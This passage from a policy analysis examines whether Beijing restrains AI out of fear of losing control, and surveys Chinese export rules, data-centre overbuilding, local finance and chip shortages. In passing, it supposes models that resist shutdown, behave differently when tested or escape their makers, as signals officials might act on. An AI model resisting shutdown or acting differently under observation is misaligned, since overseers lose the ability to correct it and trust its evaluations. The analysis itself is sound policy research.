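The clearest evidence for this view would be a case where a central agency withheld money, computing power or permission for a training run because it feared losing control of the model. No such case seems to have entered the public debate. MIRI compiled its memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate on AI, so it had good reason to include one, but the memo lists speeches, international declarations and a Chinese safety institute instead. The five specialists in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech don't mention one either, and Lu says that China imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large models on which companies build their products.

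A case could still turn up in Chinese company filings, procurement notices or interviews with people who work at the developers, all of which a thorough search would have to include. A few documented limits also resemble what this view predicts.

Among the measures by central agencies, draft export rules come closest to this kind of restraint. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies would have to register before exporting them. Days later a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and could release models openly and license them overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

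Beijing was thus granting or refusing leading developers permission by name, but the permission was for exports, and the targets in the account were data, sensitive uses and computing power. Companies could not export models trained on China's "core data", for example. The ministries also want to ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These rules fit fears of misuse and of losing valuable technology.

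*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. That exemption is consistent with a fear of losing control, since a company can switch off a service it runs. But a model that might escape its makers would be as dangerous on a server in Hangzhou as on one in Singapore, and the draft rules do nothing about that danger within China.

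The Chinese developer Z.ai also set a limit of its own in August 2026, when it delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the numbers needed to run or modify it. Z.ai was worried about hackers and kept the most sensitive features for security partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations", according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

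Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified the model after publication. Z.ai still published the weights in October, about two months later. The delay shows that safety concerns can hold back a Chinese model. But Z.ai had already trained the model, its stated concern was misuse, and it presented the decision as its own.

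DeepSeek went further around the start of December 2026 and published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. This too is a company's own policy. It could start to restrain training if DeepSeek stopped runs when a model failed a test, or if regulators made other companies do the same.

### Could the restraint be secret?

Supporters of this view can reply that a Chinese official would not need to publish an order. A phone call to a company's founder might be enough, and neither side would have much reason to talk about it.

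This is a fair point, because Chinese regulators do give informal instructions. But these sometimes become public, as the instructions to local state companies about computing centres did. An order to stop a large training run would affect hundreds of engineers, free thousands of chips and delay a product that customers were expecting, so journalists and rival companies would have a good chance of noticing.

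Suppose each such order had an even chance of becoming public within a year, independently of the others. The chance that five would all stay secret is then about 3 per cent. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence against a regular practice, but weak evidence against one or two interventions. It is weaker still if officials act early, because a company that never starts a training run has no idle chips that might reveal the order.

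A secret order would also require an official who knew that a training run was coming, could judge its danger and had the authority to stop it. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the Asia Society argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The argument is about talks between China and the United States, but it applies just as well to restraint within China.

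China has some of the necessary expertise. Its AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together leading scientists, several of whom have warned about extinction. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that the association faced obstacles to turning its ambitions into influence. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, likewise thought that academic debate had limited effect on policy. Both wrote in 2025, before Xi's speech, and the scientists may have more influence now.

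Even so, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded a month after the speech that Beijing had not decided how to balance development and security. He notes that Chinese law commits the state to both, and that the government insists on both even when they conflict. If the leadership has not decided what companies may publish, it seems unlikely to have secretly decided what they may train.

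Two officials could also support the same decision for different reasons. If a city asked Beijing to approve a very large data centre for an AI developer, the NDRC might object that the city could not afford the debt, while a security official might worry about what the developer would train there. If either objection were enough to block the project, removing one would not change the outcome, and Beijing would probably cite only the debt in its published decision. Fear of losing control would then be a real motive but would not have reduced AI spending. It would reduce spending only where the economic objection was absent or too weak to stop the project.

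### Facts that would separate the two motives

A single refusal will rarely show why Beijing refused. Four facts about it would help.

| Question | If the worry is waste | If the worry is loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the limit? | Owners with heavy debts or few customers | Developers of the most capable models, even profitable ones |
| When does it tighten? | When rents fall or centres stand empty | When models gain dangerous abilities or evade tests |
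| Which agency acts? | The NDRC, the finance ministry or bank regulators | The CAC, the science ministry or security agencies |
| What lifts it? | Signed customers, more capital or less debt | Passed safety tests, reliable shutdown or better monitoring |

Which agency acts is the least reliable clue. The NDRC helped issue the 2023 rules on AI services, and it could delay a project on another agency's behalf. The CAC might object to a model because of its output about the Party.

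Timing can also be misleading. If Beijing tightens a limit just after an AI breakthrough, when demand for chips is usually rising, it is unlikely to be worried about empty data centres, but it could be responding to misuse. If it acted a week after a Chinese model helped criminals shut down a hospital, the timing would be weak evidence that it feared losing control. The evidence would be stronger if it acted after a model resisted shutdown with nobody outside the company involved.

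The condition for lifting the limit is the best evidence of what the officials wanted. Suppose a developer has paid for 50,000 chips and has enough electricity to run them, but Beijing tells it to wait. If officials relent when the developer finds more customers, they were worried about waste. If they want proof that engineers can interrupt the model and that it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, they were worried about control. If they ask for both, the condition that takes longer to meet determines when the training run can start.

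## Whether the warnings have changed what local governments do

Central agencies were warning local governments about data centres in 2021, four years before Xi made much the same complaint. In their plan for the national hubs, *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs* (2021), the NDRC and other agencies told officials to avoid a headlong rush and a mismatch between supply and demand. That December the NDRC told localities to "resolutely avoid the blind and disorderly development of data centers", according to Data Center Dynamics' *China says local government should stop blind and disorderly development*. The NDRC's main concern then was energy, because China had promised to limit its carbon emissions, according to China Daily's *Green data centers in focus* (2021).

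Another warning is unlikely to change much unless officials lose something by ignoring it. Beijing can make that happen by striking down unfair local subsidies, setting common rules for attracting investment, limiting government funds, refusing permission for large data centres, cutting bond quotas, and marking officials down in their appraisals.

### Subsidies, investment promotion and funds

The State Council's Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since August 2024, require local governments to check their policies before issuing them. A city may not give tax breaks or subsidies to particular companies unless national law or the State Council allows it. The market regulator can inspect local policies and order corrections.

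The regulations cover every industry, including AI, but a city can defend its compute vouchers in two ways. A voucher open to any company that rents computing power does not obviously favour one company over another. The State Council also allows exceptions for policies that promote scientific and technological progress, as long as no fairer policy would work and the city sets an end date.

The regulator does not seem to have publicly struck down any compute vouchers, and cities have kept issuing them. Wang and colleagues report that Shanghai, Zhuhai and a development zone in Hangzhou introduced new computing incentives in early 2026. A planning official in one eastern city told them that some AI companies had taken subsidies and then closed or run off, leaving few assets for the government to recover.

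In August 2025 the NDRC promised a common standard for investment promotion, Caixin reported, which could deal with vouchers more directly. But nine months later, according to Wang and colleagues, industry officials in several Yangtze delta cities were still asking Beijing for guidance on the details of vouchers, so the standard either had not been issued or had not settled the question.

In January 2025, the State Council told local governments not to set up government investment funds to attract companies, and required counties to get approval from a higher level of government for any new fund. The rules cover funds that invest in AI, but they do not cap AI investment. The State Council also asked funds to be patient and accept some losses, which makes it easier for a province to invest in a young AI company. A county that cannot start its own fund can still ask the city or province to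 invest.

### Permission to build

The most specific rule is in the *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres* (2024), which the NDRC and three other agencies issued a year before Xi's question. Under it, a city should "in principle" plan no new large data centres if equipment fills less than half the racks in its data centres that have been running for at least a year. The agencies also want companies to put large new centres in the hubs' designated clusters first.

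The agencies can enforce this through the energy review that new projects must pass, and they promise to punish anyone who builds without one. But they also tell local governments to speed up the same review for AI centres in the national layout and to guarantee their power supply. A province that wants to build therefore has good reason to get its project into the layout.

The 50 per cent rule would stop few of the centres that economists complain about. It counts occupied racks, so a hall full of idle servers would pass. Sheng and colleagues cite an industry estimate that average rack occupancy is about 58 per cent, so a city with average occupancy could keep building.

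The rule also covers only large centres. Chinese regulators usually call a data centre large when it has at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 7.5 megawatts in total. A centre with 1,000 AI chips needs about 125 servers, which at ten kilowatts each would use 1.25 megawatts, a sixth of the threshold. Most of the small local centres with too few customers would not have triggered the rule.

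Keji Sishao reports that the NDRC took a stricter position in October 2025, saying that nobody should "in principle" build large data centres outside the national hubs. The report does not name a document, and another passage it attributes to the same announcement closely matches the 2024 plan. This is weak evidence of a new ban, because the commission may have been repeating an old policy.

The controls appear to have some force. Local state companies look for ways round the informal instructions against building, which suggests that someone enforces them. Huxiu also reports that by July 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. The target in the 2024 plan was for the hubs to have 60 per cent of new capacity of all kinds by the end of 2025. But some of this concentration would have happened without any rule, because the hub regions include Beijing,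 the Yangtze delta and the area around Guangdong, where companies would want computing centres, and places like Inner Mongolia with unusually cheap power.

### Bonds and promotions

While the NDRC was trying to control where data centres went, the State Council was making them easier to finance. The finance ministry gives each province a yearly quota of special-purpose bonds. Until December 2024, provinces could spend the money on only 11 types of project. They can now fund anything not on a "negative list", according to Trivium China's *Local governments get more flexibility over SPBs* (2025).

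The list of projects that special-purpose bonds cannot fund includes government offices, vanity projects and theme parks, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). Trivium China reports that it also includes projects with no financial return. A computing centre with a forecast of rental income is still eligible, even if the forecast is optimistic. Cheng (2025), in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*, calls the new rules the largest change to the bonds in ten years.

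The same document raised the ceiling on bond money used as project capital, which applies to a province's construction bonds as a whole. If a province issues 100 billion yuan of these bonds, it can now use 30 billion as capital instead of 25 billion. Where banks want capital to cover a fifth of a project's cost, the extra 5 billion supports 25 billion yuan of building. Computing centres would get only part of this, since they compete with roads, ports and industrial parks.

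Beijing has not visibly tightened the bond quotas since Xi's warnings. The 2025 total was a record 4.4 trillion yuan, up 12.8 per cent, according to S&P Global (China) Ratings' *Decoding the 2025 Two Sessions* (2025). The agency's *China's Fiscal Policy in 2025* (2025) found that the allocation had shifted from containing risk towards promoting growth. The 2026 total is also 4.4 trillion yuan (Cao, *Local Government Special-Purpose Bonds*, 2026). Provinces use some of this to replace hidden debt and pay overdue bills, so the amount left for construction may have fallen. But some provinces can now review their own bond projects under a pilot scheme, so Beijing has fewer chances to reject a weak computing centre.

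Appraisals could be the most powerful tool, since officials' promotions depend on them. Xi's calls for a "correct view of performance" apply to every industry, as does the threat in the October 2026 opinions to punish blind investment. That threat is only two months old, and no official appears to have been publicly punished over a computing centre.

Shanghai is an example of how appraisals can constrain local governments. In its call for new data-centre projects, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) made each district responsible for its projects' energy use and counted that energy towards the district's appraisal. A district that backed a poor data centre would have less energy left for a more worthwhile project, such as a factory.

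### What localities have built and dropped

In July 2026, a year after Xi's question, towns and counties were still announcing large projects. Shatian, a small coastal town in Dongguan, Guangdong province, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some big cities are losing investment to such places.

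Shatian is much better evidence than Jiashan that the warnings have not stopped local ambition. Jiashan belongs to one of the clusters that Beijing designated for the Yangtze delta hub, so a large data centre there fits the national plan, and its builders had probably started before Xi spoke. Shatian announced its plan a year after he spoke. It lies in the Guangdong hub region but outside the designated cluster, which is in Shaoguan, in the north of the province.

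In a draft policy from around 2022, Dongguan's government proposed far stricter rules. Data centres would have been allowed to expand only if equipment filled at least 80 per cent of their existing racks. Districts and towns would have had to offset a new centre's energy use by cutting other energy-hungry industries. If a developer failed to break ground within two years, officials would normally have refused to renew the project's energy approval. A 100 billion yuan park on an empty island would be hard to reconcile with the aims of that draft.

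In June 2026 Chongqing's government set a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). But it wants companies to build some of that capacity in Xinjiang, in the far west, to use the region's renewable power. This is still expansion, though it is closer to what Beijing has asked for than building another centre in every district would be.

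Deals in favoured regions have grown much larger. At a computing conference in Inner Mongolia on 12 July 2025, two days before the date on Xi's speech, Hohhot, the regional capital, announced agreements worth 20 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Hohhot advances AI, green computing with landmark projects* (2025). The August 2026 conference produced deals worth either 136.1 billion or 186.46 billion yuan, depending on the count. TMTPost's *2026 Green Computing Conference Signs 13 Projects* (2026) uses the lower figure, which comes from one state news agency, and The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* attributes the higher one to Xinhua. The 2025 total may cover fewer kinds of deal, but both 2026 figures are several times larger.

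Some projects have stalled. Keji Sishao reports that Pingzhi Information, a digital-reading company that moved into computing, announced nine successful bids but signed formal contracts for only three. Another listed company, Aurora Optoelectronics, wrote off its entire investment in a computing firm that had suspended its business. These accounts, like those of the Guangzhou centre where work stopped early in 2026, suggest trouble with money or orders and mention no instruction from Beijing.

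Visible projects may understate the warnings' effect, because a computing centre that a mayor drops before announcing it goes unrecorded. Much of the recent building was also planned or started before the warnings. Sheng and colleagues cite a November 2024 survey that found nearly 400 centres under construction or in planning, well over twice the number then in operation.

### Ulanqab's 25 gigawatts

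Ulanqab, where Xi told officials in October 2026 to finish their computing centres on schedule, shows how far signed contracts can exceed what has been built. Xinhua reported that by mid-November companies had signed for more than 25 gigawatts of computing equipment there. JRJ published the same figure two days later and credited local public data, so both reports probably use the city's own count of signed projects.

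The local total had grown quickly since the summer. The numbers below come from Inner Mongolia Daily (June), Science and Technology Daily (October) and Xinhua (November).

| 2026 | Signed projects | Contracted racks | Capacity in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 89 | 5 million | 172,000 petaflops |
| Mid-October | 109 | Over 7 million | 190,000 petaflops |
| Mid-November | 109 | Over 7 million | 220,000 petaflops |

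Seven million racks is almost half of the 14.45 million that Keji Sishao says were in use in China in March 2026.

The city's electricity use gives an idea of how much computing capacity is running. Its computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 9 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua. That is an average draw of 0.49 gigawatts in 2025 and 1.03 gigawatts in 2026. If use is growing steadily, the draw will reach about 1.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly a twentieth of what companies have signed for. Equipment rarely runs at full power, so installed capacity must be somewhat higher, but this cannot explain most of the gap.

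Part of the explanation is that companies sign for a whole campus and build it in stages. Envision, a wind-turbine and energy company, opened a campus in August 2026 that it plans to expand to 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates from satellite images that a campus run by the data-centre company VNET has 221 megawatts of computing equipment and will have 700 by the third quarter of 2027. In the city's high-tech zone alone, nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 projects.

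Customers also want computing centres built faster. Hu Xingzan, chief technology officer of Envision's computing centre, told the business outlet LatePost that customers used to accept a construction time of a year, then nine months, then six. Some now want delivery in two or three months, because expensive chips sit idle until the building is ready. JRJ reports that one project manager said his contract cost him 500,000 yuan for each day of delay. Builders have responded by acquiring land, putting up halls and ordering large equipment early. A company that expects such customers has good reason to sign for more land and power than it can use yet, and several companies may be preparing for the same customer.

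Announcing a project can also benefit the company and the host city before construction starts. In April 2026 the solar developer Jinko Power said it would spend 24.5 billion yuan on a 1-gigawatt computing centre in Zhongwei, and its shares rose by about 40 per cent in a week, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The host city gets a bigger investment total to report to its superiors.

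Ulanqab's contracts would be very hard to fulfil within a few years. Huxiu calculates that a 1-gigawatt campus running at 90 per cent load uses about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so twenty-five would use about 197 billion. *12 Direct Green-Power Projects Approved for Computing Facilities* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that the National Energy Administration expects all of China's computing centres to use 800 billion in 2030. Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people, would need about a quarter of that.

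A local planning official told Xinhua that undeveloped wind and solar sites around a new industrial park could supply more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and that this would cover future increases in demand. By Huxiu's measure, 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year would run less than 4 gigawatts of capacity. The city can meet future demand only if companies build a small part of what they have signed for, or if it finds much more power elsewhere.

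The signed projects are even further from having the money they need. Huxiu puts total investment in them at more than 500 billion yuan, about four times the city's annual output. That is about 20 billion yuan per gigawatt, which might pay for buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's 221 megawatts cost $8.4 billion, which must include the chips. At that rate, 25 gigawatts would cost about 6.4 trillion yuan, well above the 4 trillion the NDRC cited for computing networks nationwide up to 2030.

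Ulanqab's mayor, Liu Haiquan, does not seem to expect most of the contracts to become working computing centres this decade. He told Xinhua that the city hoped to pass 1 million petaflops during the 2026–2030 plan, and Envision expects its campus alone to reach 1 million once it is complete. The mayor may, however, have picked a target he could easily beat.

The number of signed projects stayed at 109 in the month after Xi's visit, while operating capacity grew by about 16 per cent. This is what Xi had asked for, but Huxiu reports that the total had already reached 109 in August. If that is right, signing had paused before he arrived.

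Unfulfilled contracts do little harm if companies can drop them cheaply, unless the city builds roads, substations and power lines for tenants who never come. Liu Junping, an official in the high-tech zone, told Xinhua that the zone arranges land, renewable power and recycled water before a project arrives, and sizes projects to the water and electricity available. Limiting projects in this way should prevent the most unrealistic ones, if officials do it when companies sign rather than waiting until construction begins.

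### What happened in solar power and electric cars

Beijing has pushed harder against involution in solar panels and electric cars than in computing. In November 2024 the industry ministry raised to 30 per cent the share of a new solar factory's cost that it expected manufacturers to fund with their own capital. In early July 2025 it summoned the heads of leading solar companies and pressed them to stop disorderly price-cutting and retire outdated capacity.

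The price of polysilicon, the material from which most solar cells are made, responded quickly, rising from about 35 yuan a kilogram at the start of July to about 50 by September. But capacity remained far above demand. The biggest producers discussed buying up and closing about a third of the industry's plants, but didn't set up a company to do this until December 2025. Although Beijing wanted less competition, the market regulator warned the producers a month later against agreeing on output and prices among themselves.

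Since January 2019, the NDRC has had a rule for the car industry that resembles what some economists now want for computing. A province can host a new electric-car company only if its car factories have used more of their capacity than the industry average for two years, and if earlier newcomers there have reached their planned output. A newcomer could still enter the industry by buying a struggling carmaker that already had a licence. In 2024 Chinese car factories used only about 72 per cent of their capacity, according to the National Bureau of Statistics.

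The recent campaign changed how carmakers behave, but factories were much slower to close. In June 2025, under pressure from ministries, the largest carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. Many also turned from open price cuts to cheap loans and trade-in bonuses, which lower what a buyer pays without changing the advertised price.

These results give little reason to hope that the campaign will stop local governments from building computing centres. In both industries, Beijing changed prices or payment terms within months but had much less success reducing surplus capacity. Beijing also wanted solar panels to cost more, whereas it wants cheap computing for AI Plus, so raising prices, the campaign's quickest method, would work against its own policy.

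### What a binding threshold would need

Sheng and colleagues propose a rule that would apply whether or not officials heeded a warning. A region would receive a yellow warning if it used less than 40 per cent of its computing power, and a red one if it used less than 30 per cent. Officials would suspend approvals for new centres in any region under warning and cut its special-purpose bond quota for the following year.

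This would be a drastic change. CAICT found that customers used about 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 per cent, according to Keji Sishao. A region with that rate would get a yellow warning. Sheng and colleagues themselves cite an average of 30 per cent, which is at the threshold for a red warning, from the research institute of Inspur, a server maker.

The government would first have to define "use". Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also puts average use at about 30 per cent, but he estimates that chips carry about 50 per cent of a full load and deliver about 60 per cent of their rated performance, and multiplies the two. A region with those averages would get no warning if officials counted only load, but would be close to a red warning if they counted performance too.

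Someone independent would also have to collect the numbers. Keji Sishao reports that the national computing network's monitoring platform already connects to about 70 per cent of China's AI computing resources. If the rest includes many small local centres, the platform would miss the places where the rule matters most.

A rule based on a region's average chip use could stop a busy data centre from expanding. Suppose customers use 9,000 of a city's chips 20 per cent of the time and the other 1,000, all in one centre, 95 per cent of the time. The average is 27.5 per cent, so the city could not approve an expansion of the busy centre. Judging each owner separately would avoid this, but a local state company with an idle centre could then set up a new company to build the next one.

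Cities could also meet the threshold by giving out more compute vouchers. That would be harder under Shanghai's 2022 requirements, which said each project had to support at least 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax a year for every kilowatt of rack power. The smallest allowed project, at 18 megawatts, therefore needed 3.6 billion yuan of revenue and 180 million yuan of tax a year. A poor western city could not meet Shanghai's figures, but it could set lower ones and still find out whether customers were earning anything from the chips.

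Suspending approvals would not stop a state company from buying servers without formally building a centre. The cut in bond quotas might, because the province would lose money whichever company owned the idle chips. Sheng and colleagues do not say how large the cut should be. The average province's share of the 4.4 trillion yuan quota is about 140 billion, so a 5 per cent cut would take away 7 billion yuan, more than the cost of Jiashan's data centre.

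## Whether restraint reaches the companies that build the most capable models

China could close every half-empty local computing centre without slowing its most capable AI if the companies building that AI do not depend on those centres. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and a few others train most of the leading Chinese models. They are short of chips even though national figures suggest that most of the country's AI computing capacity goes unused. The shortage and the surplus mostly involve different chips.

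### Three national figures

The industry ministry's figure is the most favourable, with equipment filling 71.4 per cent of the racks in China's computing facilities at the end of June 2026 (Zhou and Tang, 2026, *China's AI Computing Capacity Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*). Saige Dadao, citing CAICT, reports that only 36.8 per cent of the 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 were used. Guo Jin, drawing partly on Inspur, puts GPU utilisation at about 30 per cent.

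All three figures can be right because they measure different things. The ministry's figure covers every kind of computing facility, including older ones that store files and run ordinary software. The other two cover only AI computing and are for 2025.

The two lower figures are harder to reconcile. If customers used 36.8 per cent of the hours, and the chips averaged 30 per cent of capacity with idle hours counted as zero, the chips must have run at about 82 per cent of capacity while in use. That is believable if "utilisation" only means that a chip is busy, but not if it means the share of a chip's theoretical speed, because CAICT considered 40 to 50 per cent good for a large cluster in its 2025 report. At 45 per cent while in use, the chips would have averaged only about 17 per cent over all hours. CAICT and Inspur may also have looked at different centres.

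The card-hour figure is probably a poor guide to the biggest AI companies. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, but more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards went to the Chinese market in 2024, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by CAICT. Some of those cards were small and some were not yet running in 2025, but the gap is too wide for the card-hour total to include most of the country's chips. The total may well leave out many of the chips that large internet companies run for their own use.

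*Beyond the Benchmarks*, a report by the bank JPMorgan, mentioned an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle, and the figure spread through the Chinese AI industry in mid-2026. Xinzhi Guanchasuo objects that it lumps together traditional hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI centres. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with racks that are more than 70 per cent full, unless "idle" means lightly used.

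Counting idle centres instead of idle chips can also be misleading. Suppose 80 small centres with 100 chips each are idle, while 20 large ones with 10,000 chips each are fully booked. Then 80 per cent of the centres are idle, but only about 4 per cent of the chips.

Guo Jin makes a similar mistake by comparing China's 36.8 per cent with a vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North American data centres. Vacancy measures unleased space, and American tenants can also leave chips idle in space they have leased. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the 28.6 per cent of racks without equipment. That is still far worse than 1 per cent, but the gap is less than half what Guo Jin's comparison suggests.

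### Idle and scarce chips

The main difference between busy centres and idle ones is the make of chip. Guo Jin reports that centres with chips from Nvidia or Huawei's Ascend line have more business than they can handle, and that customers have already booked their new capacity. Centres with chips from smaller Chinese brands are mostly idle. Developers already know Nvidia's and Huawei's software, but they have to rewrite code for other makers' chips. CAICT's *Intelligent Computing Services Research Report* (April 2026) describes the cost of rewriting as huge, and it can outweigh a low rental price.

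Size is a less reliable guide to how well a data centre does. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more have usually filled over 70 per cent of their racks, but Guo Jin estimates that their servers are only 25 to 40 per cent utilised. The best centres with about 1,000 chips do much better. Most centres with fewer than 500 chips are losing money in a price war, except for a few with a dependable customer such as the government.

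These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Nvidia and Ascend centres are full, since many of the largest clusters use those chips. Guo Jin may be counting a chip as "full" once a customer has reserved it, but measuring server use by the work the servers do.

Among owners, the state telecom carriers are expanding their AI computing businesses quickly. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew by 130.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's AI computing business grew by 95 per cent. Some small local centres have also found customers. In Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, a computing centre filled more than 80 per cent of its capacity within three months of offering DeepSeek's models, according to CAICT. CAICT chose it as a model case, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that such a centre can be useful for running finished models.

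Location matters as well. Guo Jin compares each region's share of AI computing capacity with market estimates of its share of demand:

| Region | Share of capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Western China has about three times as much data-centre capacity as its share of demand would justify. Its data centres can still train models for eastern companies, because training does not need instant responses. They are less suitable for services that do, such as self-driving cars. Guo Jin says data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai.

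Guo Jin also estimates that China is about 17 per cent short of high-end AI computing, based on expected demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026 and total AI capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June. But that capacity had grown by 177 per cent in a year, and at the same pace China would add the missing amount in about two months. If companies are still short of chips after that, they lack a particular kind of chip, and adding other kinds will not help.

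CAICT says that pretraining, the long first stage in which a large model learns from huge amounts of text, needs a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips or more. It cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days, which is 60 million card-hours. The 2.4 billion card-hours that went unused in China in 2025 equal 40 such runs, but they were spread over many centres with different chips, so a developer could not have combined them for even one. The leading models of 2026 also need far more computing than GPT-4 did.

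### What the leading developers are short of

In May 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle and suggested that the company might spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had planned (GMT Eight, *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending*, 2026). Wu was justifying that spending to investors, so he had good reason to stress demand. His remark also covers only whether the cards were in use, so it would be true even if many were working at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

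Other companies' behaviour also suggests a shortage of chips. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions, which a company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to do. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough chips.

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips. Saige Dadao estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Huawei gets about 43 per cent of this capacity and Cambricon, another chip designer, about 11 per cent. More than a dozen other companies share the rest.

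Developers get around the shortage in two ways. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent design or back their own chips, and Alibaba has installed more than 100,000 of its own in its public cloud. They also rent computing power abroad. An engineer in Hangzhou can write code that runs on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and until recently American rules allowed this because the chips never entered China. Saige Dadao reports that investment in computing centres in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, about a third of it Chinese-backed.

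None of this involves the data centres that Xi and the central agencies have complained about. A developer that cannot get enough Nvidia or Ascend chips will turn to its own chip designers or to data centres in Johor before it considers a county's half-empty data centre with little-known processors.

### What Rhodium Group counted

*Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group in September 2026, is the fullest study of how these companies pay for their expansion. The study, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, covers 13 companies: the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom carriers; the model developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators.

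Spending on AI infrastructure is forecast to rise by 103 per cent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It grew by 33 per cent in 2025. This acceleration after Xi's first warning makes it hard to argue that the warnings restrained the largest companies. They might have spent even more without the warnings, but any restraint is too weak to keep spending from doubling in a year.

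The 932 billion yuan total seems to include at least one company outside the survey. Rhodium calls ByteDance's larger spending plan the biggest contributor to growth in 2026, but ByteDance is not among the 13 companies surveyed. The total also includes state telecom carriers, which build partly because Beijing wants them to, so it reflects more than private companies' enthusiasm.

Much of the year's spending was still to come when Rhodium published, but the early results were consistent with a sharp rise. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than analysts had expected in January.

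Income is far smaller. Seven Chinese developers had combined annual recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion, according to iFeng's *Seven Chinese AI Developers' Revenue Reaches $10.7 Billion* (2026), an account of the study. Annual recurring revenue is a recent month's subscription and usage fees projected over a year, and the months used here range from March to August 2026. ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion and Z.ai $1.6 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion.

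Reports of the study often add that this revenue covers less than 8 per cent of the year's investment. The calculation is correct, but the investment total includes Tencent and the telecom carriers, which are not among the seven developers. Data centres and chips also last for several years, and some of the income from AI appears elsewhere in a company's accounts. Tencent, for example, credits AI with helping to raise its advertising revenue by 22 per cent in the second quarter. The gap between spending and income is still very large, so these companies depend on money from other sources.

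### Chips, cash, lenders or Beijing

In 2025, large Chinese cloud companies were limited more by the supply of chips than by money. That December, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS found that these companies were investing only about half of the cash from their operations, compared with 71 per cent for their American counterparts, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

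Chips became somewhat easier to get in 2026. Rhodium reports that SMIC was making more of them and that access to Nvidia's H200 appeared to be easing. Spending then rose so fast that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the money left after investment, turned negative. It was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

The limits on chips and cash are connected. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, almost as much as the 59 billion it recorded as investment. If it was paying early to secure scarce chips or rented computing power, the chip shortage was using up its cash.

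Analysts disagree about whether hardware or finance is the greater limit. The rating agency Moody's calls access to advanced hardware China's biggest constraint, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Wright told the New York Times finance "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. Both may be right, since Moody's is describing the present and Wright the long run.

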